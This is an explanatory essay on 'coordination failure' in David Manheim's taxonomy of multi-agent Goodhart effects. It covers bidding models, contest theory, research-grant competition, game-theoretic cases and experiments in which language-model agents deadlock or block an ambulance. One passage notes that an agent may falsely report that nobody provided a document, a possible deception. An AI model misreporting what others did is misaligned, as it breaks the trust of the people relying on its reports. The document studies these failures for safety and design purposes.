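# Coordination failure in Manheim's taxonomy of multi-agent Goodhart effects

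## From Goodhart's law to failures among several agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which two language models, acting as self-driving cars, had to clear a path for an ambulance. One had been trained to pull over to the right, as American drivers do, and the other to the left, as Indian drivers do. If each followed its own rule, the ambulance stayed stuck behind them. The pair failed to make way in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

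In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher David Manheim (2018) called such cases coordination failure, which he defined as occurring when "multiple agents clash despite having potentially compatible goals". It is the second of five ways he lists in which interacting agents undermine their own goals. The list extends Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure tends to become unreliable once somebody optimizes it, from one optimizer to several.

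### Goodhart's law with one optimizer

An agent's goal, written G, is what the agent, or the person it acts for, wants to achieve. Usually nobody can observe G well enough to act on it directly, so the agent optimizes a measurable stand-in, the metric, written M. For example, a school that wants its pupils to learn might use exam marks as its metric. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a metric to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimizes it. Charles Goodhart originally remarked in 1975, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers rely on it to control something. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace the better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, to Keith Hoskin's reformulation, which Marilyn Strathern popularized in the 1990s.

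The tracking can fail for several reasons, which neither wording explains. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes them using a simple model in which a regulator permits only those states of a system where M reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold means optimizing harder. Past a certain point, optimizing M further stops helping G or begins to harm it. Manheim's general term for this is "overoptimization failure".

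The simplest mechanism is regressional. Suppose the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise. A state with a very high M then probably has both a high G and positive noise, so G will predictably fall short of M. For example, a university that admits only the top scorers on an entrance test gets able students, but some of them scored above their ability because they had a good day. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

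Even an unavoidable Goodhart effect need not be ruinous. In later work, Majka and El-Mhamdi studied what happens to the average of G among the states that pass the threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal keeps rising. With an independent error whose variance is half that of the goal, the goal averages about two thirds of a high threshold. They call this case benign, even though the correlation between M and G among the surviving states shrinks to zero. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, hard optimization mostly selects states with large errors. In one of their examples, where large errors also tend to accompany small values of the goal, the average goal falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

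Extremal failures occur outside the region where the relation between M and G was learned. In one version, model insufficiency, the learned relation was too simple. A straight line may describe the effect of fertilizer on a crop well at ordinary doses, where the curvature is too slight to notice, but a farmer who maximizes along the line ends up at doses where the curvature dominates. In the other version, regime change, the learned relation was correct where the data came from, but a different one holds beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so the usual link between the reading and the damage no longer holds at the top of the scale.

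In a causal failure, the optimizer's own action changes the link between the metric and the goal. An operator may use an accurate model of the wind over a plain to site windmills, but a large number of windmills slows the wind and makes the model wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can occur without uncertainty or prior misunderstanding. They also include cruder interventions, such as a teacher altering marks, which raises the metric without improving the pupils' education.

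### A regulator and an agent who games it

All of this can happen when the optimizer is the only agent. Manheim and Garrabrant added an adversarial category for cases with a second agent, whose goal differs from the regulator's and whose actions make the regulator's metric fail.

In their formal example, a regulator's optimization completes a selection that an agent has begun. The regulator's metric is M = G + X, where X is something irrelevant that the metric happens to pick up. The agent sees this choice of metric and then favours states in which the product of X and its own goal is high. If X averages zero, this doesn't help the agent by itself, because X is negative as often as positive and the product carries no information about the agent's goal over all states. But the regulator then discards every state with a low M. The remaining states mostly have a positive X, and among those a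 high product does mean a high value of the agent's goal.

In the other adversarial cases, the regulator creates the problem by paying for results. In the standard example, which may be legend, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money.

In both patterns, one party sets a metric and another exploits it. This scheme does not cover two agents that each have their own metric and are not in conflict. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that there were "clearly further dynamics worth exploring" and left them for later.

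### What changes when every agent optimizes

Manheim defines multi-agent optimization failure more broadly. It occurs when an agent that can achieve good outcomes in some scenarios behaves in ways that harm its own outcome because of what one or more other agents do. Either the function that the agent optimizes no longer matches its goal, or the relation it learned between its actions, the metric and the goal has changed. The failure may or may not involve malice, and the system as a whole need not break down. The definition applies regardless of how the agents learn, but Manheim assumes that they can act on the world, which excludes AIs that are isolated from their surroundings or only answer questions.

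Failure in this sense means a bad outcome for the agent itself. Pricing programs that collude to keep prices high and profit from it have therefore not failed, even though their customers pay more. Hammond and colleagues count collusion as a separate failure mode because they are interested in harm to anyone.

Manheim argues that such failures should be common because no learner can inspect all the states of a complex system. Each learner therefore works from a simplified model, and a controller whose model is simpler than the system will control it imperfectly. (Manheim gets this last claim by turning around a theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in control theory.) Once other agents are present, their behaviour is part of the system, so an agent's model of its surroundings has to include a model of them, even if the designer never wrote one down. Designers often treat the others as background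 noise or assume that none of them is hostile, and either assumption amounts to a poor model. Any approximation is likely to be worst far from the data that produced it. Optimization drives the system into those regions and also changes the system, including what the other agents do next. The harder an agent optimizes, the more likely it is to run into errors in its model of the others.

Manheim uses poker to show how hard it is to model other players. Without counting bets, Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible deals for two players and roughly a thousand times as many for three. Betting makes the two-player game about as large as a four-player game without betting, even when the number of raises is capped. The greater difficulty is interpreting the bets. Each bet reveals something about the bettor's hidden cards, so players must revise their estimates of the other hands after every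 bet. Their opponents know this and sometimes bet to mislead them. A good player therefore needs a model of how the opponents reason, including how they reason about that player.

The poker case also shows the limit of the argument. According to Manheim, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm already played two-player no-limit Hold'em at a superhuman level, though it fell far short of fully solving the game. A model with errors can evidently be good enough to win. The argument establishes that there will be errors to find, but not how large they are or how often they do harm. Manheim described the failures seen up to 2019 as minimally disruptive.

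The whole list depends on the assumption that each agent optimizes its metric without explicitly coordinating with the others or knowing anything about them in advance. For coordination failure, this comes close to assuming the failure itself, since agents that could compare plans beforehand would often have no conflict. Still, being able to communicate is evidently not enough. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) reports experiments in which honest and competent agents fail to collaborate even though they exchange messages to arrange meetings.

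### The five modes

| Failure mode | What happens | Opponent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | The agents' combined actions push the system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate, and a single-agent failure follows | No |
| Coordination failure | Agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible | No |
| Adversarial optimization | An opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model of how others can influence the system | Yes |
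| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent feeds the victim false evidence, or hides true evidence from it | Yes |
| Goal co-option | An opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on, and changes the victim's reward, data or output | Yes |

Manheim's example of accidental steering is a pair of simple pricing programs on Amazon. Each set its price by applying a fixed formula to the other's, and together they raised the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Neither was designed to harm the other. In adversarial optimization, by contrast, a chess engine might learn which openings a particular rival plays badly and steer towards them. In input spoofing, a seller might plant false reviews to mislead a rating system. Goal co-option interferes more deeply with the victim's system. For example, an attacker with access to a classifier's training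 data might flip some of the labels, so that the classifier learns to misclassify.

Only accidental steering and coordination failure can occur without an opponent, though the line between the two is less clear than it looks in the table. Manheim found them worrying for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, because they can occur even among agents that are trying to cooperate. Against the three adversarial modes, a designer can at least look for an enemy or keep hostile agents out, but these measures don't help if every agent is benign. Manheim told system designers that giving agents cooperative goals does not guarantee how the systems will behave together.

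The list went through three versions. Manheim first posted it on a discussion forum in 2018 and asked for feedback. The definition of coordination failure already had its present wording, but most examples came from human affairs, there were no formal models, and Manheim was unsure whether the list was complete or whether its entries overlapped. Manheim added the models in the paper, including the ones in which agents overspend on capturing a shared resource. A preprint appeared in October 2018 under a different title. Manheim submitted the article to a journal in February 2019, and it was published on 5 April. In that version, Manheim called the list conceptually complete but acknowledged that most of the examples involve only two parties or agents that are individually benign, and that larger groups might fail in more specific ways.

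Six years after Manheim's paper, Hammond and colleagues surveyed multi-agent risks and named it as the report most similar to their own. They found overoptimization a useful lens for some of the risks but not all. They sorted failures by the agents' goals, calling a failure to cooperate miscoordination when the goals are the same and conflict when they differ. Manheim's phrase "potentially compatible goals" covers cases of both.

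## How competition for a shared resource wastes it

The paper contains two formal models of coordination failure. In Model 2.1, which Manheim calls unintended resource contention, the agents may want different things from the same resource. In Model 2.2, unnecessary resource contention, they all want the same thing. In both models, the loss occurs because the agents spend so much on capturing the resource that they have too little left for using it.

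### The two models

Model 2.1 starts with a fixed resource, for instance a stock of computing time, that several agents can put to use. Agent i has a limited budget fᵢ. It first makes a bid cᵢ for the resource and receives a share equal to its fraction of all the bids:

Rᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

It then chooses an amount sᵢ to spend on using that share, out of whatever the bid has left in the budget. A utility function U gives the value that this spending produces from this much of the resource. The agent's goal Gᵢ is the sum of these values over all agents, so each agent benefits when the others use their shares well. (In the full notation an agent can also divide its money between several kinds of use.)

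Capturing the resource is zero-sum because the agents' shares always add up to one. If every agent doubles its bid, the shares stay the same and every agent has less money left. Using the resource can be positive-sum because what one agent produces from its share takes nothing from the others and also counts towards their goals.

Manheim's remarks on the model only make sense if agents may value the various uses of the resource differently, although the formula, read literally, gives them all the same goal because its sum runs over every agent. If their preferences are the same, no agent gains by changing the allocation, and all the money spent on contending for it is wasted. If their preferences differ, they may fight for control of the allocation and all end up worse off. A less capable agent can also damage its own goal by capturing resources that it then uses badly.

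In Model 2.2, all the agents have the same reward function. Manheim holds that they will still overspend if they do not coordinate, but he cites results in welfare economics rather than deriving this. The equations for coordination failure include a goal but, unlike those for accidental steering, no metric. So they don't specify what an agent maximizes when it picks its bid, and the size of the waste depends on this.

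### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, since Manheim gives none. Two agents, each with a budget of 10, bid for shares of a resource of size 1. An agent that spends s on using a share R produces a yield of √(s·R), so it needs both money and some of the resource. Both agents aim to maximize the total yield. If they make equal, negligible bids, each gets half the resource and keeps almost all its budget. Each then produces about √(10 × ½), or 2.24, for a total of about 4.47.

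Now suppose that each agent uses its own yield as its metric. Maximizing √(s·R) amounts to maximizing s·R. If the agent bids c out of a budget f, and the other agents' bids add up to C, that product is

(f − c) · c / (c + C)

At the best bid, a slight increase would raise the agent's share by the same percentage as it lowers the money left for use. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero expresses this:

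1/c − 1/(c + C) = 1/(f − c)

With n identical agents, all of them choose the same bid, so C = (n − 1)c. The left side becomes (n − 1)/(nc), and solving for c gives

c = f · (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

Two agents therefore each bid a third of their budget, or 3.33. Each still gets half the resource but has only 6.67 left to spend on it, so the total yield falls to 3.65, a loss of 18%. This is an equilibrium because neither agent can raise its own yield by changing its bid while the other's stays the same. With ten agents, each bids 47% of its budget. As the number of agents grows, each bid approaches half the budget and the loss approaches 29%. Bids go no higher because agents need money to use the resource they win.

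### When the waste survives shared goals

If the only change is that each agent now maximizes the total yield and knows that the other does too, both have a reason to cut their bids. When one agent bids slightly less, starting from equal bids, a little of the resource goes to the other agent, which uses it equally well. The lower bidder also has more money to spend on its own share, so the total yield rises.

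Unequal bids don't rescue the waste either. A higher bid uses up money and moves some of the resource from one agent to the other. This can raise the total only if the resource yields more at the margin in the bidder's hands than in the other's, which cannot be true of both agents at once. At least one of them therefore always gains by bidding less, and no pair of positive bids is an equilibrium. (The sharing formula breaks down when nobody bids at all. If the agents then split the resource equally, the total is 4.47 and the waste is gone.)

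So identical goals are not enough to produce the loss that Manheim ascribes to Model 2.2. The loss can come from a metric that differs from the goal, as when agents who want a high total yield each maximize their own yield, or from a wrong belief about the other agents. Suppose both agents want the highest total, but each takes the other for a selfish competitor who will bid 3.33. Each agent's best reply is to bid about 1.8 to keep a reasonable share of the resource. Both do so, and the total comes to 4.05, a loss of 9%. If each agent saw the other's bid and expected it to be 1.8 again, its best bid would drop to about 1.2, and further rounds would reduce the bids and the waste even more. Manheim's assumption that agents know nothing about one another in advance allows for the wrong belief, but the loss then depends entirely on that assumption.

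If the agents' goals are compatible but not identical, the waste can last even when neither agent is mistaken. Suppose each agent counts its own yield in full and the other's at half weight. Each then wants the other to do well, and both know this. In equilibrium, each still bids 2, a fifth of its budget, and their total yield is 4.00, 11% below the achievable maximum. Both would prefer that they both bid negligible amounts, but neither gains by cutting its bid alone.

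The loss from unequal ability can occur without any spending on capture. Suppose one agent produces only half as much as the other from the same money and resource. The total is highest, at 3.54, when the abler agent has four fifths of the resource, and drops to 2.83 when the weaker agent has that share instead. Bidding could help here if it moved the resource towards the agent that uses it better. Manheim's models don't include this possible benefit, but it is the main reason funders hold competitions.

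### What contest theory predicts

Economists had studied such spending for decades before 2019. In their terms a contest is a situation in which people put in effort to win a prize, such as a lawsuit, a monopoly or a research grant. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys the field. One of its standard rules is the sharing formula of Model 2.1, and the share can stand either for a fraction of the prize or for the probability of winning all of it. If n identical contestants compete for a prize worth V and a unit of effort costs k, each contestant's effort in equilibrium is

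(n − 1)V / (n²k)

Multiplying by n and by k gives the total cost, (n − 1)V/n. Two contestants together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend nine tenths of it. The waste is larger than in the worked example because these contestants pay from outside the prize and don't need to hold anything back to use it. The total doesn't depend on k, the cost of effort, so if effort becomes cheaper, contestants supply more of it and spend as much as before.

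In the laboratory, people spend even more than this. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that average effort in 30 experiments with this rule was 72% above the equilibrium prediction. With three contestants, an excess of that size would bring total spending above the value of the prize, and in some experiments participants did lose money on average. One explanation is that people enjoy winning, since participants who put effort into a contest with no prize also put in more than others when there was one. Impulsiveness and mistakes also seem to contribute. The theory was better at predicting the direction of changes. Total effort rose with the size of the prize, generally rose with the number of contestants, and fell when luck mattered more.

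### Scientists competing for grants

Manheim's own example of resource contention is research funding. Spending on any field of science may benefit everyone, but scientists disagree about which work matters most and compete for a fixed pool of money. The effort they put into seeking grants is lost to research, and Manheim says the result is sometimes a net loss. This resembles the case with half weights more than the case with wrong beliefs, because scientists know that their competitors also want science to advance.

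Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, model such a case. A funder can support only a certain fraction of investigators, called the payline. Each investigator has a project whose scientific value the funder cannot observe, and decides how strong a proposal to write. Writing takes time that the investigator could have spent on science, but the model assumes that a third of the lost science is recovered because writing sharpens ideas. A strong proposal takes less work if the idea is good, so the competition helps the funder find good projects.

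If the review panel ranks proposals perfectly, everyone whose project is above some threshold value writes an equally strong proposal and wins, and everyone else stays out. Writing a proposal that strong takes an investigator exactly at the threshold as much effort as the grant is worth, so that investigator gains nothing by competing. Investigators with better projects can write the same proposal with less effort, so they still gain something. As the payline falls, the threshold moves up towards the best projects and this gain shrinks. Gross and Bergstrom's formulas, with their baseline parameters, give a waste equal to 58% of the value of the funded research when 45% of investigators win, and 78% when 15% do. If only one of a great many proposals can win, the waste approaches 100%.

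The waste cannot exceed 100% of the value of the funded research as long as investigators care only about the science, because none of them would put more into a proposal than the project is worth. Manheim's net loss therefore requires some other incentive, and Gross and Bergstrom add private rewards for winning, such as promotion or prestige. If these are worth a quarter as much as the best possible project, the waste at a 15% payline comes to 105%, and the funder could do more for science by handing out the money at random.

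A partial lottery, in which the funder draws the winners from all proposals that clear a bar, would also help in the model. The waste as a proportion of the funded value then depends on how many proposals clear the bar, not on how many win. If 45% qualify and 15% win, the waste is again 58%, compared with 78% without the lottery. The average funded project is less valuable, at 0.66 instead of 0.81 where the best is 1, but after subtracting the waste, each award adds 0.28 to science instead of 0.18. Field evidence is scarce, though *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* reports a lower estimated cost for a German funding line that drew lots before reviewing proposals.

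Gross and Bergstrom chose their parameters for illustration, and most measured costs are far lower. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at two British research councils, with a response rate of 11%. The average application cost £24,445 in people's time, about 3% of the sum requested. Since only 23% of applications succeeded, the cost for each funded grant was 13% of its value, and applicants bore 89% of this. Earlier estimates for grant schemes cited in the paper include 14% in Australia and 20–35% for a fund in New Zealand.

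Some schemes appear to waste much more. In *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024) cite an evaluation which found that grant writing took up 30 to 50% of the funding from the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme. They report 25 to 50 days of work per proposal, or 100 to 500 days per funded project. In one private call in computer science, 1,090 applicants competed for two awards worth $120,000 in total, so the applications cost more than the awards were worth if the average application took more than $110 worth of effort.

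These percentages measure money, while the model's measure scientific value, so they do not test the model directly. Some of the effort is also useful, since 85% of the British applicants told Pollitt and colleagues that applying helped them develop new collaborations. A net loss seems unlikely for an ordinary national scheme, but quite possible where very few applicants can win.

There is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the loss. If the value of winning determines how hard people compete, shorter applications should save little time. After Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them, Gross and Bergstrom report. Researchers can also compete by submitting more proposals instead of better ones. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* calls this a "Scientist's Dilemma",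 in which each scientist benefits from submitting as many proposals as possible, although the extra proposals don't increase the total funding. If they all agreed to submit fewer, they might save time and keep the same chances of being funded.

The competition can also change what gets funded. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (Müller, 2026) draws on almost four decades of applying for grants and judging applications. In Müller's experience, panels favour projects whose results the applicant can specify in advance, so admitting uncertainty counts against a proposal. Some consultants advertise success rates of 65% for one European scheme, about three times the average. The essay offers a practitioner's observations and no measurements of its own, but it identifies a metric missing from Manheim's equations, the quality of the proposal as reviewers see it.

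AI has recently made proposals much easier to write. Applications to 12 research funders rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, a summary of a survey by the Research on Research Institute. Quality rose too. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026) reports that only 5% of applications fell short of the threshold for further consideration in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. The survey does not yet establish how much of either change is due to AI. Contest theory predicts both changes when proposals for a limited number of awards become easier to write, and it gives no reason to expect that applicants will save anything overall. The waste could even grow if AI makes a poor idea as easy to write up as a good one. In Gross and Bergstrom's model with perfect ranking and no private rewards,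 making the two equally easy to write up raises the waste at a 15% payline from 78% to 88%.

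## Is it a distinct failure, and is it Goodhart's law?

Scientists who put too much into grant applications and two cars that pull over to opposite sides of the road both fit Manheim's definition of coordination failure, but they have little else in common. The cars' goals don't conflict, and a single message would solve their problem. The scientists already know what is going wrong, and each still has a reason to write another proposal. Whether coordination failure is one kind of failure depends on whether having "potentially compatible goals" is enough to group such different cases together.

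### Three situations under one definition

Suppose each of two drivers gets 1 if both pull over to the same side and 0 otherwise. Both going left and both going right are equilibria, and neither driver prefers one to the other. They fail only because each must choose without knowing the other's rule. If they guess, they block the road half the time. Once they have a common rule, neither driver gains by breaking it.

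A stag hunt is harder to get right. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes from Rousseau the story of hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, though any of them may leave to chase a passing hare. In the book of the same name, Skyrms specifies that a hunter's chance of catching a hare doesn't depend on the others and that nobody can catch a deer alone. Suppose ten hunters get 4 each if they all join the hunt, staying out pays 3, and joining a hunt that someone else deserts pays nothing. Joining is then the better bet only for a hunter who is more than 75% sure that everyone else will join. If each of the nine partners is 95% reliable, independently of the rest, the chance that they all turn up is 0.95⁹, or 63%, which is too low. The hunt would be worth joining with at most five such partners.

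Everybody joining and everybody staying out are both equilibria, although all ten prefer the deer. Manheim cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) for situations like this. One of Yudkowsky's examples is the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Buyers and sellers might all be better off on a rival site, but whoever moves first finds nobody there to trade with. Yudkowsky finds it unsurprising that people miss a good outcome that isn't an equilibrium, but frustrating when a better equilibrium exists and they can't get to it.

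Manheim adds that escape can be difficult even when the agents share goals. The hunting example supports this, but only barely. Suppose all ten hunters want the largest total catch. If the other nine join, a hunter who also joins raises the total from 3 to 40. If any of the nine stays out, joining loses the group one hare, worth 3. A hunter now needs to be only 7.5% sure that all the others will join. But a hunter who is certain that somebody will desert should still stay out, so the poor equilibrium remains.

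In a prisoner's dilemma, confidence in the other agent doesn't help. Suppose both agents get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the agent it betrays gets 0. Each agent gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up with 1. Two agents that bid for a resource and count each other's yield at half weight face a mild version of this dilemma, since each gains by outbidding a partner that bids very little. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shared goal of maximizing the total would remove the problem, because cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the other agent does.

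All three situations satisfy the definition, but they need different remedies. Telling drivers which side of the road to use solves their problem. Telling a hunter that the others intend to come may or may not be enough. Telling a prisoner that the other will cooperate doesn't help unless the payoffs also change.

### The border with accidental steering

Accidental steering, the first mode on Manheim's list, can also affect agents that want the same thing. In Model 1.2, each agent controls one variable and uses it as its metric. Their shared goal equals a constant plus the sum of all the variables if that sum is within a threshold, and the constant minus the sum if it is beyond the threshold. Take a threshold of 10 and four agents that each add 3. Any three of them would bring the sum to 9 and put the goal 9 above the constant, but all four bring the sum to 12 and put the goal 12 below the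 constant. The agents cannot see one another's variables, so none knows that it should hold back.

The definition of coordination failure does not clearly exclude this case. The agents' goals are identical, and a plan to add 2.5 each would have given the best possible result. The model also contains a version of the drivers' problem. If the agents knew the threshold and pursued the shared goal directly, every division that adds up to 10 would be an equilibrium, including three agents adding 3 and one adding 1, and the agents would have to settle on one division.

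Manheim's own wording slips here. Manheim uses the phrase "this type of coordination failure" to introduce the model's example, which is overfishing across several regions, where each group sees only its local fish until the whole population collapses.

Reading the word "clash" literally is the clearest way to separate the two modes. In accidental steering, the agents push in the same direction, and their pushes are useful until the system reaches a limit. In coordination failure, they work against one another, which can cause harm even when the system is far from any limit, as when two cars block an ambulance on an otherwise empty road. In the bidding model, each bid partly cancels the others from the start. Halving every contribution in Model 1.2 brings the sum down to 6 and removes the harm, whereas halving every bid leaves the shares unchanged and still wastes some money.

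This test sorts the formal models well enough, but not every real case. Fishing fleets, for example, both push a stock towards collapse and take fish that other fleets could have caught. Manheim also notes that fishing groups are usually selfish, so the case involves the prisoner's dilemma too.

### An old problem under a new name?

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that much of it looked familiar. Coordination failure seemed to the reader to be a large-scale prisoner's dilemma, which other fields, such as law and political science, had surely dealt with already. The reader added that overfishing would occur even if everyone knew exactly where it would lead. Manheim agreed that there were many connections and named others in public policy, mediation and research on teams, but tracing them all seemed to him a very large project of doubtful use to people working on AI.

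Manheim did not simply adopt game theory, because game theorists usually assume common knowledge of goals, meaning that every player knows what the others want, knows that they know it, and so on. Real agents lack this knowledge. An agent with a limited model of the world may be unable to model everyone else's preferences completely. A theorist can allow for uncertainty about the other players, but must then specify which goals they might have and how likely each one is, and the true goal may not be among them. Manheim accepts that one could write the failures as games, but the specifications would be more complicated.

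The reader's label fits fleets that knowingly overfish. It does not fit the two drivers, because neither is tempted to defect. They fail because they lack knowledge. Missing knowledge can also lead agents with the same goal to overbid, which requires either a wrong belief or a wrong metric. Still, conventions and stag hunts are standard games too. Manheim's argument explains why real agents may fail in them, but it doesn't make those failures a new kind. The paper makes a more modest but useful contribution by warning designers who think they are building a single optimizer that they may be building a player in a game with other agents.

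### Is coordination impossible?

Manheim also makes a much stronger claim, that coordination "can in general be considered impossible", and cites a theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1973. Gibbard proved that in any voting scheme with at least three possible outcomes, either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting a preference.

This result limits how much rule design can achieve when people disagree. But it shows only that an opportunity for manipulation exists somewhere, not how often voters will find it or how bad the consequences will be if they do. It is also irrelevant when everybody wants the same outcome, since nobody then has a reason to misreport anything.

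Hammond and colleagues describe a simple solution for agents with the same preferences, in which one agent announces what it will do and the rest adapt to it. The leader has no reason to lie, nor the followers to deviate. The leader is a dictator in Gibbard's sense, but this is harmless when all the agents have the same preferences. The agents still need a way to communicate, enough time to use it, and some awareness that they need to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect difficulties to remain where complexity, delay or privacy hinders communication. Gibbard's theorem would fit better with a later remark in Manheim's paper, that agents can exploit the mechanisms meant to coordinate them.

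After calling coordination impossible, Manheim cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined how communities manage shared resources. In Manheim's reading, people can limit overuse only if they anticipate or notice the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues list monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions among the conditions that can sustain a commons. They doubt that voluntary restraint would be enough for AI agents, because an organization that tells its agents to hold back will soon lose out to others that don't.

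These conditions are demanding, but people have met them, so "in general impossible" can only mean that no method works for every group in every situation. The claim is more plausible under Manheim's assumption that the agents have no explicit coordination and no prior knowledge of each other, but only because that assumption rules out most of what Ostrom's communities relied on.

### Sorting failures by what the agents want

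Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, where agents share a goal, from conflict, where they don't. Agents share a goal only if they have identical preferences over outcomes. Teammates who win or lose together meet this standard, but two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not. When agents' goals differ but are not completely opposed, Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. This includes wars, lawsuits and the depletion of a common resource.

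Manheim's category includes both miscoordination and conflict. The blocked ambulance is miscoordination, and so is overbidding in Model 2.2, where all the agents have the same reward function. Competition for grants is conflict, and so is Model 2.1 when the agents prefer different uses of the resource.

The distinction between miscoordination and conflict matters because the two may respond differently to better AI. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, while greater capability may make conflict worse. Manheim expected more sophisticated agents to be more likely to trigger the failures on his list. If coordination failure includes both kinds, neither forecast can be right for the whole category.

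A failed stag hunt is hard to classify by incentives. The hunters' preferences are not identical, since one may go home with a hare while another gets nothing. Read literally, the definition therefore puts ten hunters who all settle for hares in conflict, although none of them wanted anything at another's expense. Hammond and colleagues soften the definition by allowing miscoordination between agents whose goals are largely shared but not identical. The phrase "potentially compatible goals" describes the hunters more naturally.

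Taxonomies published in 2026 don't agree on where to draw the line between coordination failures and incentive failures. Reid and colleagues separate miscoordination among cooperating agents from failures of strategy and incentive, much as Hammond and colleagues do. Their miscoordination consists largely of misunderstandings, such as a booking agent that fills gaps in a vague request with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. They say that incentive failures arise among agents whose principals, the people or organizations they act for, have divergent interests. Yet in one of their examples, a single organization gives a team of agents a daily allowance of calls to a paid software service. Each agent draws on it freely for its own task, and all the tasks stall when the allowance runs out. These agents share one principal, and they clash because each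 has a narrower task than the organization's goal, which is very close to what Manheim had in mind.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) uses "miscoordination" more loosely, to describe individually rational agents missing a deal that could benefit them all. In its example, an agent selling licences to a creator's work receives a dozen requests at once and may raise the price because it assumes demand is high. Hammond and colleagues would classify a lost sale as conflict, because the buyer and seller want different prices.

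Incentives play a smaller part in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026). The paper groups its test scenarios as cooperative, mixed or competitive, but classifies the 20 observed failures by the part of the interaction that broke down, such as finding the right partner or checking that partner's claims. This helps in practice because motives are hard to observe. If an agent wrongly reports that nobody provided a document, an outsider can't tell a mistake from a deception without the logs.

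### Does a metric go wrong?

The best argument for calling coordination failure a Goodhart effect comes from the bidding model. An agent with no rivals can safely use its own yield as its metric, because its own yield is the total. With a second bidder, an agent can increase its own yield while reducing the total, which is the goal. Suppose the two agents from the worked example, each with a budget of 10, both bid 0.1. If one raises its bid to 1, its own yield rises 29%, from 2.22 to 2.86, while the total falls 14%, from 4.45 to 3.81. The agent's own optimization causes this loss. The mechanism is the same as with the windmills that slow the wind, except that the agent takes from another optimizer.

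Manheim's general definition of multi-agent failure is broader, since it also covers learned relationships that other agents disrupt. For example, a car trained to pull over to the right has learned a rule that works on American roads, but the rule fails when the car beside it was trained in India, where cars pull over to the left.

But suppose every agent had a perfect measure of its goal and optimized that instead. The agents that overbid because they were maximizing their own yield would bid less. The two cars would still block the ambulance, since they were never wrong about what they wanted. The hunters would still go after hares, and the prisoners would still defect, because each prisoner already optimizes exactly what it cares about. Manheim's statement of scope supports the same conclusion, since it excludes failures that do not directly involve overoptimizing a metric, and the equations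 for coordination failure contain no metric.

It seems better to reserve the term "Goodhart effect" for agents that pursue a stand-in, such as their own yield or a reviewer's score, at the expense of what they want. Some of Manheim's resource contention fits that description, but the blocked ambulance does not. A defender could count a false belief about other agents as a kind of broken measure, but then almost any misjudgement of another agent would be a Goodhart effect, and the term would no longer help a designer decide what to fix. Even this broader definition would exclude the hunters, who may be entirely right that their partners are unreliable.

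## What experiments with AI agents show, and what helps

The experiments below test the behaviour that Manheim called coordination failure, though nobody designed them to test his taxonomy. Most of the models date from 2025, so the failure rates may not hold for current systems. The changes that helped are more instructive than the rates because they show what the agents were missing.

### Identical agents reaching for the same fork

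The dining philosophers problem is a standard computer science problem from Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork and hold on to it, nobody ever eats. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave this problem to groups of five agents running on the same language model. At each step, all the agents chose at the same time whether to grab the left fork, grab the right one, put down what they held, or wait. The researchers prompted each agent to avoid deadlock, maximize the group's total meals and share the meals fairly, so all the agents had the same goal.

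A run counted as a deadlock as soon as every agent held exactly one fork, or if the agents had not eaten enough after 30 steps. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that picked actions at random deadlocked in 13%. With 20 or 30 runs for each model, the gap between GPT-5.2 and the random agents could be due to chance, but the other four models clearly deadlocked more often than the random agents.

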